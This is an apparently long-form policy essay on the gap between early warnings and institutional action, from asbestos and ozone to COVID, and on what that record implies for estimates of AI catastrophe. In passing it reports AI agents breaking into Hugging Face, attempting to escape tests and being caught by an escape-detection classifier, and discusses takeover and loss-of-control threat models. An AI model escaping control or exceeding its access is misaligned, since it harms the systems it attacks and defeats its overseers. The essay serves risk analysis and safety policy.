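The main response came after visible harm in the financial crisis, the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the regulation of social media and Britain's lockdown. Most American action on frontier AI also followed visible harm, though the harm was slight. There are more exceptions than one might expect. Taiwan inspected flights before it had any Covid cases. Moderna designed its vaccine when few people outside China were ill. Several governments banned CFC aerosols before anyone had measured a loss of ozone, and Anthropic withheld a model before criminals could use it. The EU proposed its AI Act before ChatGPT existed, though after years of complaints about biased software.

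Most of these early steps imposed little burden compared with the harm people feared, and whoever took them needed little agreement from others. The AI Act differs on both counts, and it took by far the longest to come into effect.

A much larger collection of cases supports the same conclusion. For *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency asked specialists to date the first warnings about 14 hazards and trace how regulators responded. According to the report's account of asbestos, the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that the dust was injurious, and the government decided in 1998 to ban white asbestos, the last common type. A full remedy took a century, although Britain did act earlier by requiring factories to control the dust from the early 1930s.

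The European Environment Agency published a second volume of case studies in 2013. The agency's *More or less precaution?*, by David Gee, found precautionary action in only five of the 34 cases in the two volumes and described a "decades-long delay" between warnings and action. Companies that stood to lose money often prolonged the delay. The makers of leaded petrol, for example, dominated research on its safety from the 1920s to the 1970s.

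Gee also describes three hazards that regulators responded to promptly, after between four and seven victims each: a drug given to pregnant women, a chemical used to make plastics, and a pesticide. The victims' conditions, very rare cancers or a loss of sperm, were so unusual that doctors or the victims themselves could connect them to a cause. Smoking killed far more people, but lung cancer was common enough to have other explanations, and about 40 years passed before governments applied what researchers knew. So the number of victims seems to matter less than how easily somebody can trace the harm. If an AI system broke into a hospital's computers, the harm would be easy to trace, as it was with the pesticide, but if one gave millions of people slightly bad advice, the harm could have other explanations, as lung cancer did.

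Even obvious harm does not guarantee a response. Testimony to the Senate HELP Committee in 2012 described a series of dust explosions in factories. Federal investigators recommended a rule after explosions in 2003 killed workers in several states. Two years after the recommendation, sugar dust exploded at a Georgia refinery and killed 14 people, and three years after that, iron dust killed five in Tennessee. OSHA dropped the planned rule from its agenda in 2017.

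Fast-changing products pose a problem that sugar dust does not. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) warns that by the time researchers have clear evidence of harm, the maker has often modified the product and can claim that the new version is safe. AI companies replace their leading models within months, so they could respond this way to almost any study that finds harm from a particular model.

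### What became of the stopgaps and the lasting fixes

In most of the cases, stopgaps came well before structural fixes. The gap was almost two years in the financial crisis, nearly three after the flash crash and nine for ozone. Bank runs and pandemics still have no lasting fix. Social media broadly fits the pattern, since German rules and extra reviewers preceded the EU's wider duties by about five years. China is an exception because it went straight to general rules. The United States is another, because California's frontier law took effect months before the emergency measures of 2026. The vaccines are a partial exception, since lockdowns were a stopgap while they were being developed, but the vaccine was the lasting remedy.

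Governments later weakened many of the fixes. Congress and regulators relaxed parts of Dodd-Frank, and regulators withdrew the main rule prompted by Silicon Valley Bank's collapse before it took effect. The EU postponed its high-risk AI rules, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the US health department cancelled vaccine projects that might have shortened the next pandemic. China softened its chatbot rules before they took effect. But governments strengthened the ozone treaty twice within five years, the price bands for shares are still in place, and social media regulation has so far become stricter, although it started late.

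The difference is probably that some rules keep costing companies money after they comply. Bank capital rules cost banks money every year, so banks always have a reason to lobby against them, while the public's interest fades after a crisis. DuPont and its rivals, by contrast, had no reason to want CFCs back once they had switched to selling substitutes. AI safety rules currently look more like capital rules, because tests and monitoring require staff and computing power for as long as a company keeps developing models.

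### What the fast responses shared

Three conditions recur in the fast responses: someone had dealt with a similar problem before, a remedy or substitute was available, and few parties had to agree. The Federal Reserve had all three in March 2020, as did the officials who protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. Stop Logic involved only one exchange's computers. Italy and China each had a regulator with suitable rules already in place. The vaccine makers had the research on MERS, and governments removed their main remaining obstacle by paying in advance.

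Ozone is the clearest test of whether having a substitute speeds up regulation, because the same chemicals could be replaced in some uses but not in others. The United States banned CFCs in most sprays, which had a substitute, within four years of the warning. Binding limits on CFCs in refrigerators, which had none, took another nine years.

Two pairs of cases are exceptions to the pattern. Canada had more experience of SARS than New Zealand but did worse against COVID-19. The second pair, Facebook and the Federal Reserve, is more troubling because both took years to use remedies that needed nobody else's agreement. Facebook could have hired Burmese-speaking reviewers, and the Federal Reserve alone could have set standards for all mortgage lenders before 2008. The three conditions make a fast response possible, but the people in charge must also believe that they will be worse off if they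 wait.

Frontier AI in the United States meets one condition, since only a handful of companies build the most capable models. But it has little earlier practice to draw on, and a developer that gives up a more capable model has no substitute that can do the same work.

### When to start counting

In notes from June 2013 on how long governments take to regulate new technology, the writer Gwern Branwen distinguished regulatory delay from regulatory lag, which people often confuse. Delay is the time a useful technology waits for permission, and lag is the time a troublesome one goes without restriction. Software is mostly unregulated, so it is subject to lag.

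The notes estimate lags from a few examples. Enthusiasts were cheating the American telephone system by the mid-1960s, but Congress did not pass its main laws on computer crime until the mid-1980s. High-speed trading grew rapidly from 2005, and Branwen expected no significant regulation of it for years. That was broadly right, since the EU's main rules did not begin to apply until January 2018, and they left out a parliamentary committee's proposal that orders stay open for at least half a second. Legislation on self-driving cars came sooner. Nevada passed the first state law in 2011, six years after several vehicles completed a desert race. But Google had asked for that law, and it mainly gave permission, so it is better evidence about delay than about lag.

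Branwen concluded that lags are about as long as political cycles, and that an AI could therefore rise to a dominant position over five years or more without meaningful political control. The list of cases is short and hand-picked. The record since ChatGPT is also somewhat better than this forecast. Italy, China, the EU and the US Commerce Department all used binding powers over AI models within four years, although this doesn't establish that any of them has meaningful control.

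Aviation is often added to such lists, but its lag depends on the starting point. The first federal law on air safety, the Air Commerce Act, dates from May 1926, more than 22 years after the Wright brothers flew in December 1903. Hardly anyone flew at first, though. The lag is 16 years if counted from about 1910, when accidents became frequent at air shows. It is about seven if counted from the period after the First World War, when accidents became frequent again as pilots toured the country selling rides and stunts. The aircraft industry itself asked for the law because it thought the public would not fly without one.

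Some legal scholars think the idea of a lag rests on this kind of mistake. Kolacz and Quintavalla, in *The Conduit between Technological Change and Regulation*, argue that the law needs to change only when people use a technology in ways that cause problems existing law cannot solve, so social change matters more than technical change. They trace this through the history of money, data storage and windmills. In 1444 the water authority of Delfland, in Holland, decreed that drainage mills should run whenever there was enough wind. As mills multiplied, they pumped so much water into the shared storage basins that farmland was in danger of flooding. The decree had made the problem worse, because nobody knew in 1444 what so many mills would do. Water authorities began to require permits, and in 1562 Delfland fixed the water level.

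These critics are right that counting from the invention exaggerates the lag. The table mostly avoids this by counting from a warning. They are also right that general law often covers a new device from the beginning. Google tested its cars on Californian roads before any statute mentioned them, and a lawyer for the state's motor vehicle department agreed that this was legal because a human driver could take over. American employers have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. In 2009 OSHA enforced that duty against a retailer after a holiday crowd crushed a worker to death, although OSHA had no standard on crowds.

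General law has two weaknesses as a defence against new dangers. It can protect the wrong party, as Section 230 protected social networks that did not exist when Congress passed it. And a duty to remove recognised hazards shortens the decision lag but not the recognition lag, because it applies only once people recognise the hazard. Waiting for widespread use also made sense for windmills because flooded fields dry out. Kolacz and Quintavalla accept that a credible prospect of harm can justify new rules before the harm occurs, which brings them closer to their opponents than their emphasis on social change suggests.

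### False alarms and forgotten successes

Hindsight also affects which warning is counted as the first. The European Environment Agency dates the warning about CFCs to 1974 but notes that some may argue scientists missed important clues earlier. Every such date comes from searching backwards from a known disaster, and that search will nearly always find somebody who was worried. To know how hard it was to act on the warning, one would also need to count the worried people who turned out to be wrong.

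Two counts of valid and mistaken warnings gave very different results. Allan Mazur, whose book is reviewed in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, examined 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 valid and 13 (42%) mistaken. Valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions than from officials or campaigners, while the amount of press coverage did not indicate whether a warning was valid. Mazur's percentage is rough because he took his cases from an earlier project that had picked 45 out of more than 200 episodes without strict criteria.

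In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner examined 88 cases in which critics claimed that governments had regulated a harmless or trivial risk. They agreed with the critics in only four: swine flu in the United States, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. About a third of the 88 were real risks, such as acid rain, which had damaged mountain forests in the eastern United States. In another third, the science was still unsettled.

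Hansen and Tickner's figure of four in 88 doesn't measure the rate of false alarms, because they counted a case only if a government had regulated and later evidence gave high confidence that the risk was absent. They therefore excluded alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Officials still had to decide whether to believe those alarms, and that decision takes time. Mazur's figure is closer to the rate of false alarms that officials face, although his cases had already become famous.

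The proportion of warnings that are true determines how readily an institution should act on one. Suppose acting on a true warning brings a net benefit B and acting on a false one brings a net loss C. If a warning has probability p of being true, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C. With Mazur's proportions, B needs to be only about 0.7 times C. If just one warning in twenty is true, B has to be more than 19 times C. Long recognition lags are therefore easier to excuse where most warnings are false and precautions are expensive than where a precaution requires only a hundred extra reviewers.

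Governments can move early and be wrong, as the US government was about swine flu in 1976. After an outbreak at an army base in February, it began a national vaccination campaign in October that reached about 45 million people. The epidemic never came, and the vaccine caused a rare form of paralysis in some of those who received it. This was one of the fastest responses on record, so speed alone is a poor measure of how well a government responded.

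People can easily mistake successful prevention for a false alarm. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments repaired software that stored years as two digits and might have failed on that date. Little went wrong, and many people now remember the danger as imaginary. Some of the spending probably was unnecessary, since countries that did much less also had few failures, but nobody can say how much. Problems that engineers or inspectors fix before the public hears of them do not appear on anyone's list of cases.

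This biases the evidence against institutions, especially in *Late lessons*, because the European Environment Agency mostly chose cases in which warnings had gone unheeded. Another bias favours institutions, because no such list can include a failure that left nobody to record it.

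## What the record implies for low estimates of AI catastrophe

People who put the chance of an AI catastrophe near one in a thousand, and who give timely correction as a reason, are relying on a second number that they rarely state: how often institutions fail to correct a problem in time. Writing the risk as a product brings that number out:

P(catastrophe) = P(a dangerous problem arises) × P(nobody corrects it in time, given that it arises)

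The probability of an existential catastrophe from AI can be estimated by multiplying two factors. The first is the probability that a dangerous problem arises, meaning one that would end in such a catastrophe if nobody corrected it. The second is the miss rate, the probability that institutions fail to correct such a problem. Nobody has measured either factor, so the values used here are only illustrative. If the first factor is 10%, the median sceptic's estimate of 0.12% requires a miss rate of 1.2%, or about one failure in 83 such problems. A miss rate of 30% would give an estimate of 3%, which is 25 times as high.

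| Chance that a dangerous problem arises | Total if the miss rate is 1.2% | Total if it is 10% | Total if it is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.005% | 0.04% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 1% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.6% | 5% | 15% |

Two forecasters both put the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.12%, but for different reasons. One trusts institutions almost completely. The other doubts that the problem will ever arise, but expects institutions to fail nearly a third of the time if it does. Evidence about institutions should therefore change the first forecaster's estimate a great deal and the second's much less.

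### What eight cases can establish

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gave a rule for estimating a failure rate from a short record. After a given number of trials, the chance of failure next time is

(failures + 1) / (trials + 2).

The rule of succession assumes that before any evidence, every failure rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. By this rule, even if institutions had succeeded in all eight cases, the chance of failure next time would be 10%. Getting down to 1.2% would take 82 successes in a row.

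The record is worse than eight successes in eight cases. The outcome of the two AI cases is still open, which leaves six. If success means acting before irreversible harm, all six were successes, setting aside the harm to the Rohingya, and the rule of succession gives a 12.5% chance of failure in the next case. Counting social media as a failure because of that harm raises the chance to 25%. If success means preventing serious harm, even a generous count has five failures in six, which gives 75%. But the weaker standard, acting before irreversible harm, is the right one for an existential catastrophe.

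With so few trials, the estimated miss rate depends mostly on the starting assumption. Many statisticians prefer one that gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%. On that assumption, eight successes give a miss rate of 5.6%, and 41 in a row would give 1.2%. A sceptic could start out confident, as if 98 earlier problems had all ended well, which would put the miss rate at 1%. Eight more successes would lower it only to 0.93%, and one failure among the eight would raise it to 1.9%.

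The eight cases can't refute or justify a sceptic's confidence that AI catastrophe is unlikely. That confidence needs other evidence, perhaps the thousands of faults that aviation and drug regulators catch every year without anyone writing a history of them. However, those regulators mostly deal with familiar hazards and have had decades of practice.

### Problems with the calculation

The eight cases don't meet the assumptions of Laplace's rule, which are that cases are independent and have the same chance of success. A five-second halt on one exchange has little in common with a treaty that every country ratified. The Federal Reserve's 2020 rescue reused its tools from 2008, so counting both partly counts the same success twice. If the eight cases carry only as much information as four independent ones, the rule gives a miss rate of 17% after eight successes. The rule gives a rough idea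 of how little eight cases can prove, but it shouldn't supply anyone's estimate.

None of the cases threatened human extinction. Governments might try much harder if they believed everyone's life was at stake. But in every past case they could fail at first, see the damage and try again, which they could not do after an extinction.

A better defence of low estimates is that a dangerous problem has to get past several safeguards. The developer, a regulator, a competitor or the operators of the systems it attacks might catch it. If four safeguards each miss 30% of problems independently, all four miss together only 0.8% of the time, which is below the 1.2% that the sceptic needs. But this calculation depends on independence, and safeguards can share a mistake, as a dozen national banking regulators did in 2006. If a shared mistake disables every safeguard in 5% of cases, the miss rate can't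 fall below 5%, however many safeguards there are.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also divides the path to extinction into steps. A hazardous process has to affect the real world, spread widely, defeat attempts to intervene, become a catastrophe for civilisation and then defeat attempts to recover. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the rest, and the paper gives no probability. It also describes a route in which people hand over so many decisions to AI that they permanently lose control of their future. This route involves no sudden disaster, so institutions that react to incidents would have nothing to prompt them. But the sceptics' 0.12% covered only extinction and collapse, so it doesn't include this outcome.

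The calculation also assumes a single dangerous problem, but there may be several before 2100, which would raise the risk. With ten separate problems and a 1.2% chance of missing each, the chance of missing at least one is 11%.

Low estimates also rest on doubts that AI will have the goals and means to cause a catastrophe, and institutions' poor record of timely correction is not evidence against those doubts. It would help if forecasters gave separate estimates for the chance that AI will have such goals and means and the chance that institutions will fail to correct the problem in time.

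### How far AI moves during a typical delay

The miss rate depends on how fast AI advances and how fast institutions adapt. The best-known measure of AI's advance is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled professionals on software tasks and gives the same tasks to an AI agent. It then fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the time the professionals took. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, and that an agent usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

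METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole record since 2019, and at 131 days since 2023. The table applies the growth formula to four delays from earlier sections to show how many times longer the tasks AI can complete would become during each delay.

| Delay | Length | Multiple if the horizon doubles every 196 days | Multiple if it doubles every 131 days |
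|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department stops two models after their launch | 3 days | 1.01 | 1.02 |
| Anthropic finds the false police tip | 72 days | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| California gets a frontier AI law into force | 23 months | 12 | 40 |
| EU can enforce its rules for general-purpose models | 44 months | 110 | 1,200 |

Emergency action is quick enough that AI hardly changes in the meantime, but legislation is slower, and the gap between it and AI progress may be widening. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to past results and checked which best predicted the results of later models. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.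 The three measures that did show it rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results.

METR's older tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so in November 2026 it added much longer ones. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement.

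Another measure, pretraining loss, began to improve faster in 2026. This loss reflects how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before its developer trains it further to be useful. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A pseudonymous commenter, gw (2026), suggested in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of improvements at once. If so, part of the acceleration is catching up and won't be repeated.

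The more worrying possibility is that AI is speeding up AI research. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the speedup, though it had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't easily check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

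*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when such a loop would sustain itself. Better algorithms leave fewer easy improvements to find, but they also produce more capable AI, which helps with the search. If a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1% on balance, with no extra people or computers, growth speeds up by itself. On Epoch AI's capability index, this means each extra point would have to make research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues put the figure at roughly 9% for the period since coding agents appeared, and they think it is rising. Past the threshold, the doubling time would shrink as AI improved, so each year AI would change more during a delay of the same length.

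### Why a doubling of capability is not a doubling of danger

An AI that can complete tasks 1,200 times as long would not be 1,200 times as dangerous. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on messier work. METR compares an agent to a new hire or freelancer who knows nothing about the project. A time horizon is also the task length at which the agent fails half the time, and an agent that fails that often may be far too unreliable for an elaborate attack.

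Even as a measure of software ability, the horizon is uneven, because equal proportional increases don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a similar criticism of the other measures. It compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where a 15-point difference need not mean the same thing at both ends of the scale. It also warns that two measures may accelerate together because they share a flaw.

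Danger also depends on what an AI can reach and who is watching it. Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy, access and persistence alongside capability. A developer that doubles a model's horizon but removes its internet access may have made the model safer.

Danger could also rise suddenly once AI crosses some threshold. Suppose, again only as an illustration, that a catastrophe requires an AI that can do a task that takes a working year, about 2,000 hours. Getting there from 16 hours would take seven doublings, or two and a half years at 131 days each. California's 23 months would fit within that interval, but the EU's 44 would not. If a task of one working month were enough, the interval would be about 15 months, too short for either.

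Errors in measuring today's horizon affect the estimated date of reaching the threshold much less than uncertainty about where the threshold lies. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, while doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, which would move the date by only about five months.

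### Slow diffusion

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such measures track the wrong thing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the spread of those products through the economy. They argue that the spread takes decades because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factory owners, for example, gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their factories around them. If AI follows the same path, most of its effects will arrive at a speed institutions can handle, and the relevant doubling time will be years.

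This is a good argument about harms that need widespread use, such as lost jobs or biased hiring software. Regulators also have an advantage here, because safety rules are one reason diffusion is slow in medicine and aviation. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think regulation could delay deployment considerably even if research accelerates.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI will diffuse slowly is much weaker for dangers inside the companies that build it. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had not diffused anywhere, and software developers, who also do the research on AI, have adopted it faster than almost any other profession. Anyone persuaded by the argument should therefore lower the first factor in the calculation, but hardly change the miss rate for a problem that starts in a laboratory.

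### COVID-19 as a guide

In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, the safety researcher Victoria Krakovna (2020) drew on the early pandemic to consider a future in which AI transforms the world gradually. In the definition she used, world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. People often find a gradual transition reassuring because they expect institutions to have time to learn from weaker systems, act on warning signs and agree that the problem is serious.

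Krakovna pointed out that COVID-19 offered all three opportunities and that most institutions wasted them. They had seen SARS but did not adapt its lessons to a virus that spreads without symptoms, and most Western governments failed to use at least a month's warning. As late as March 2020, people were still calling the disease "just like the flu", so anyone who acted in time had to risk looking hysterical. She concluded that unless institutions improve, it isn't clear that a gradual transition would be much safer than a sudden one.

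Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, gave three reasons for doubting the comparison. The pandemic had brought new problems, such as worldwide shortages, but the causes of misbehaviour in AI would probably change little as systems became more powerful. Most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI, where he expected them to have several years. Developers can also learn from failures in weak AI systems and avoid building the same flaws into strong ones, whereas nobody can prevent new diseases from arising.

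Krakovna disputed the first reason, novelty, replying that a shortage of protective equipment was easy to predict. Others listed failures with problems that officials already understood. Shah granted that governments had failed at known problems too, so novelty could not explain the result.

His second reason is stronger than it first appears. In two months, infections that double every three and a half days double about 17 times. At 131 days per doubling, the same number of AI doublings would take six years. Measured in doublings, even the EU's 44 months were quicker than the West's two-month response to the virus. But those two months ended in emergency orders, which governments issued under existing powers while hospitals were filling up. Shah himself expected that AI might never put governments into that kind of crisis mode. If it doesn't, the relevant lag is the time it takes to pass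 and enforce a law.

The main disagreement is about prevention. One critic objected that if people can solve problems only after encountering them, they should expect to fail at the one that kills them. Shah answered that it depends on how general a lesson people draw. A company that sees an agent break out of a test can fix that one software flaw, or it can conclude that its agents will look for flaws and redesign its tests. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did some of both, removing live internet access from whole categories of work. That was a better response than most governments made to SARS, but cutting off a model's access doesn't address what leads it to try to escape.

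In a later review of her post, Krakovna still endorsed the comparison but thought governments had reacted faster to the Omicron variant. This gave her some hope that smaller AI disasters could teach institutions to respond, at least to warnings like those they had already seen. Another essay, *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, reviews the whole pandemic and advises readers to expect the median outcome, a muddle of partial solutions that most people survive. A commenter replied that this helps only if most people do survive the median outcome. That median is based on past crises that were all survivable, so it can't be used to determine whether an AI crisis would be.

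### Whether a warning shot would come, and help

Much of the sceptics' confidence depends on a warning shot. The overall miss rate therefore combines the rate for problems that come with a warning and the rate for those that don't. Suppose institutions always succeed after a warning and fail 80% of the time without one. For the overall miss rate to be as low as 1.2%, 98.5% of problems would have to come with a warning.

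In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) doubt that there will be a clear warning shot. They think an AI far more capable than people would almost certainly cause human extinction, and they argue that it would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any visible disaster would therefore come from a weaker AI, and people could draw the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, developers might say that they needed better AI to defend against the next one. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that harm would not grow in proportion to capability, so an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet.

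They also doubt that developers could learn enough from a failure. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn insulation on a wire near a leaking coolant pipe. AI developers can't trace bad behaviour to its source like this, so they retrain the model until the behaviour becomes rare. Yudkowsky and Soares cite the possibility that COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory as a warning that people failed to act on, since gain-of-function research continued largely unrestricted afterwards. President Trump has since halted federal funding for this research, which weakens the example a little. The virologist Wain-Hobson notes in *Caring, the problem within* that the halt came after 13 years of argument, and that Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed.

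Soares had used the same example earlier, in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (So8res, 2022). He argued that governments that could not stop a handful of researchers, with little money at stake, would never restrain an industry as rich as AI. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that governments are big and uneven, and can be competent at one thing while failing at something easier. He cited COVID-19 as an example, and tentatively held out about a 10% chance of sane government behaviour on AI.

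Kokotajlo asked for cases in which governments had done well at something harder. Other readers proposed the ban on CFCs, the work to fix the Y2K computer bug, and the American programme that paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons after the Cold War. One recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg's conclusion that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. That fits CFCs once substitutes existed. Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, because only nine countries have them although many governments could have built them. But nuclear weapons make no money for their owners, and two superpowers were able to pressure other countries not to build them.

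Warning shots might also work without government action. Evan Hubinger, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, commented on the same post that he mainly hoped they would change companies that already took the risk seriously. The events of 2026 partly support this. OpenAI's pauses were short, but the pauses and its new monitoring were more than the collective shrug that Yudkowsky and Soares had described a year before.

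In 2022, Eli Lifland, another forecaster, estimated the probability of each step in the whole chain: 75% that there would be a warning shot, 50% that people worried about AI would have a good plan ready, 35% that they would have the influence to carry it out, and 5% that carrying it out would make the difference between catastrophe and a good future. The product is 0.7%. The last and smallest number was, by his account, a gut feeling, so the result mostly reflects how hard he thought the underlying problem was. Still, people can raise the two middle probabilities beforehand, and prepared plans also made the fast responses of 2020 possible.

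### Whether AI could speed up institutions

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why officials may fall behind even if AI makes them faster too. They expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, while people think and learn at the same speed as before and legislatures keep their calendars. It would be as if technology advanced at its normal pace while everybody was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in it, thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

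One proposed remedy is to build AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before they are needed, and to remove the rules that stop governments from using them. Its proponents don't expect this to let institutions fully keep pace with AI, because people would still have to make the decisions.

AI seems most useful for shortening the recognition lag. Anthropic's classifier detects escape attempts in moments, where people took weeks or months, and AI can read millions of records that no inspector would open. The other lags are harder to shorten. Better summaries would not have stopped France and Germany from holding up the EU's rules. If AI had removed the EU's recognition lag and halved the rest of the 44 months, the rules would still have taken about 19 months, enough time for more than four doublings at the recent rate.

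Current models are also weak at designing new tests of AI systems, which is close to what a regulator would most want help with. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design such tests, METR's staff found none of them useful. Governments would also need to know that the AI advising them was reliable, which is part of what they are trying to find out. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations are slow to adopt AI, government departments will probably be among the last. That means nobody can count fully on both slow diffusion and AI-assisted regulators.

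### Buying time with a speed limit

The remaining option is to slow the technology. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses this with a mathematical model in which a technology is either good or bad and nobody knows which at the start. People find out as the developer scales the technology up and as side effects appear with time. Scaling up is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting postpones the benefits.

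An example with invented numbers shows what waiting is worth. Say a technology has a 90% chance of bringing a gain of 100 and a 10% chance of causing a loss of 1,000. Deploying it today is worth −10 on average. Waiting a year reduces the gain to 90. If people learn during that year whether the technology is harmful, and deploy it only if it isn't, waiting is worth 81 on average. If they learn nothing and the developer goes ahead, or if they learn of the danger but nobody can stop the deployment, waiting is worth −19. A delay therefore helps only if institutions use it to find out about the danger and can act on what they find.

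In the model, the developer knows at least as much as the regulator but gains more than society does from success, or suffers less from harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator's best protection is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may have scaled by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. Whatever the developer privately knows, society does at least as well under this cap as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself. This is because a developer this eager goes slower than the cap only when it has learned something bad, and then society benefits from the slower pace too. The cap is also the only such rule that the regulator would never later want to replace.

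They extend the model to cases where waiting gives people time to make a bad technology safe, through new laws or safety research. They assume that making it safe never becomes easier, and may become harder, as the technology grows. This assumption, which puts Collingridge's worry about entrenchment in mathematical form, gives another reason to go slowly early on.

The proofs leave out much of what makes AI difficult to regulate. The model has one developer and one regulator, who can observe how far the technology has scaled and enforce the cap perfectly. The proofs would no longer hold if there were a rival in another country, or an election, since a new president may not share the old one's aims. Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limit should be or who should set it. They consider the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments premature in hindsight, because continued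 scaling did little harm and people learned a great deal from it.

Developers are now discussing something similar. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that each company adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's loss curve but warning that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code, so a model could become much more capable without getting nearer to a limit set on loss alone. Each company would also enforce its own promise under Pachocki's proposal, and OpenAI has already rewritten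 one safety limit after experts thought a model might have passed it.
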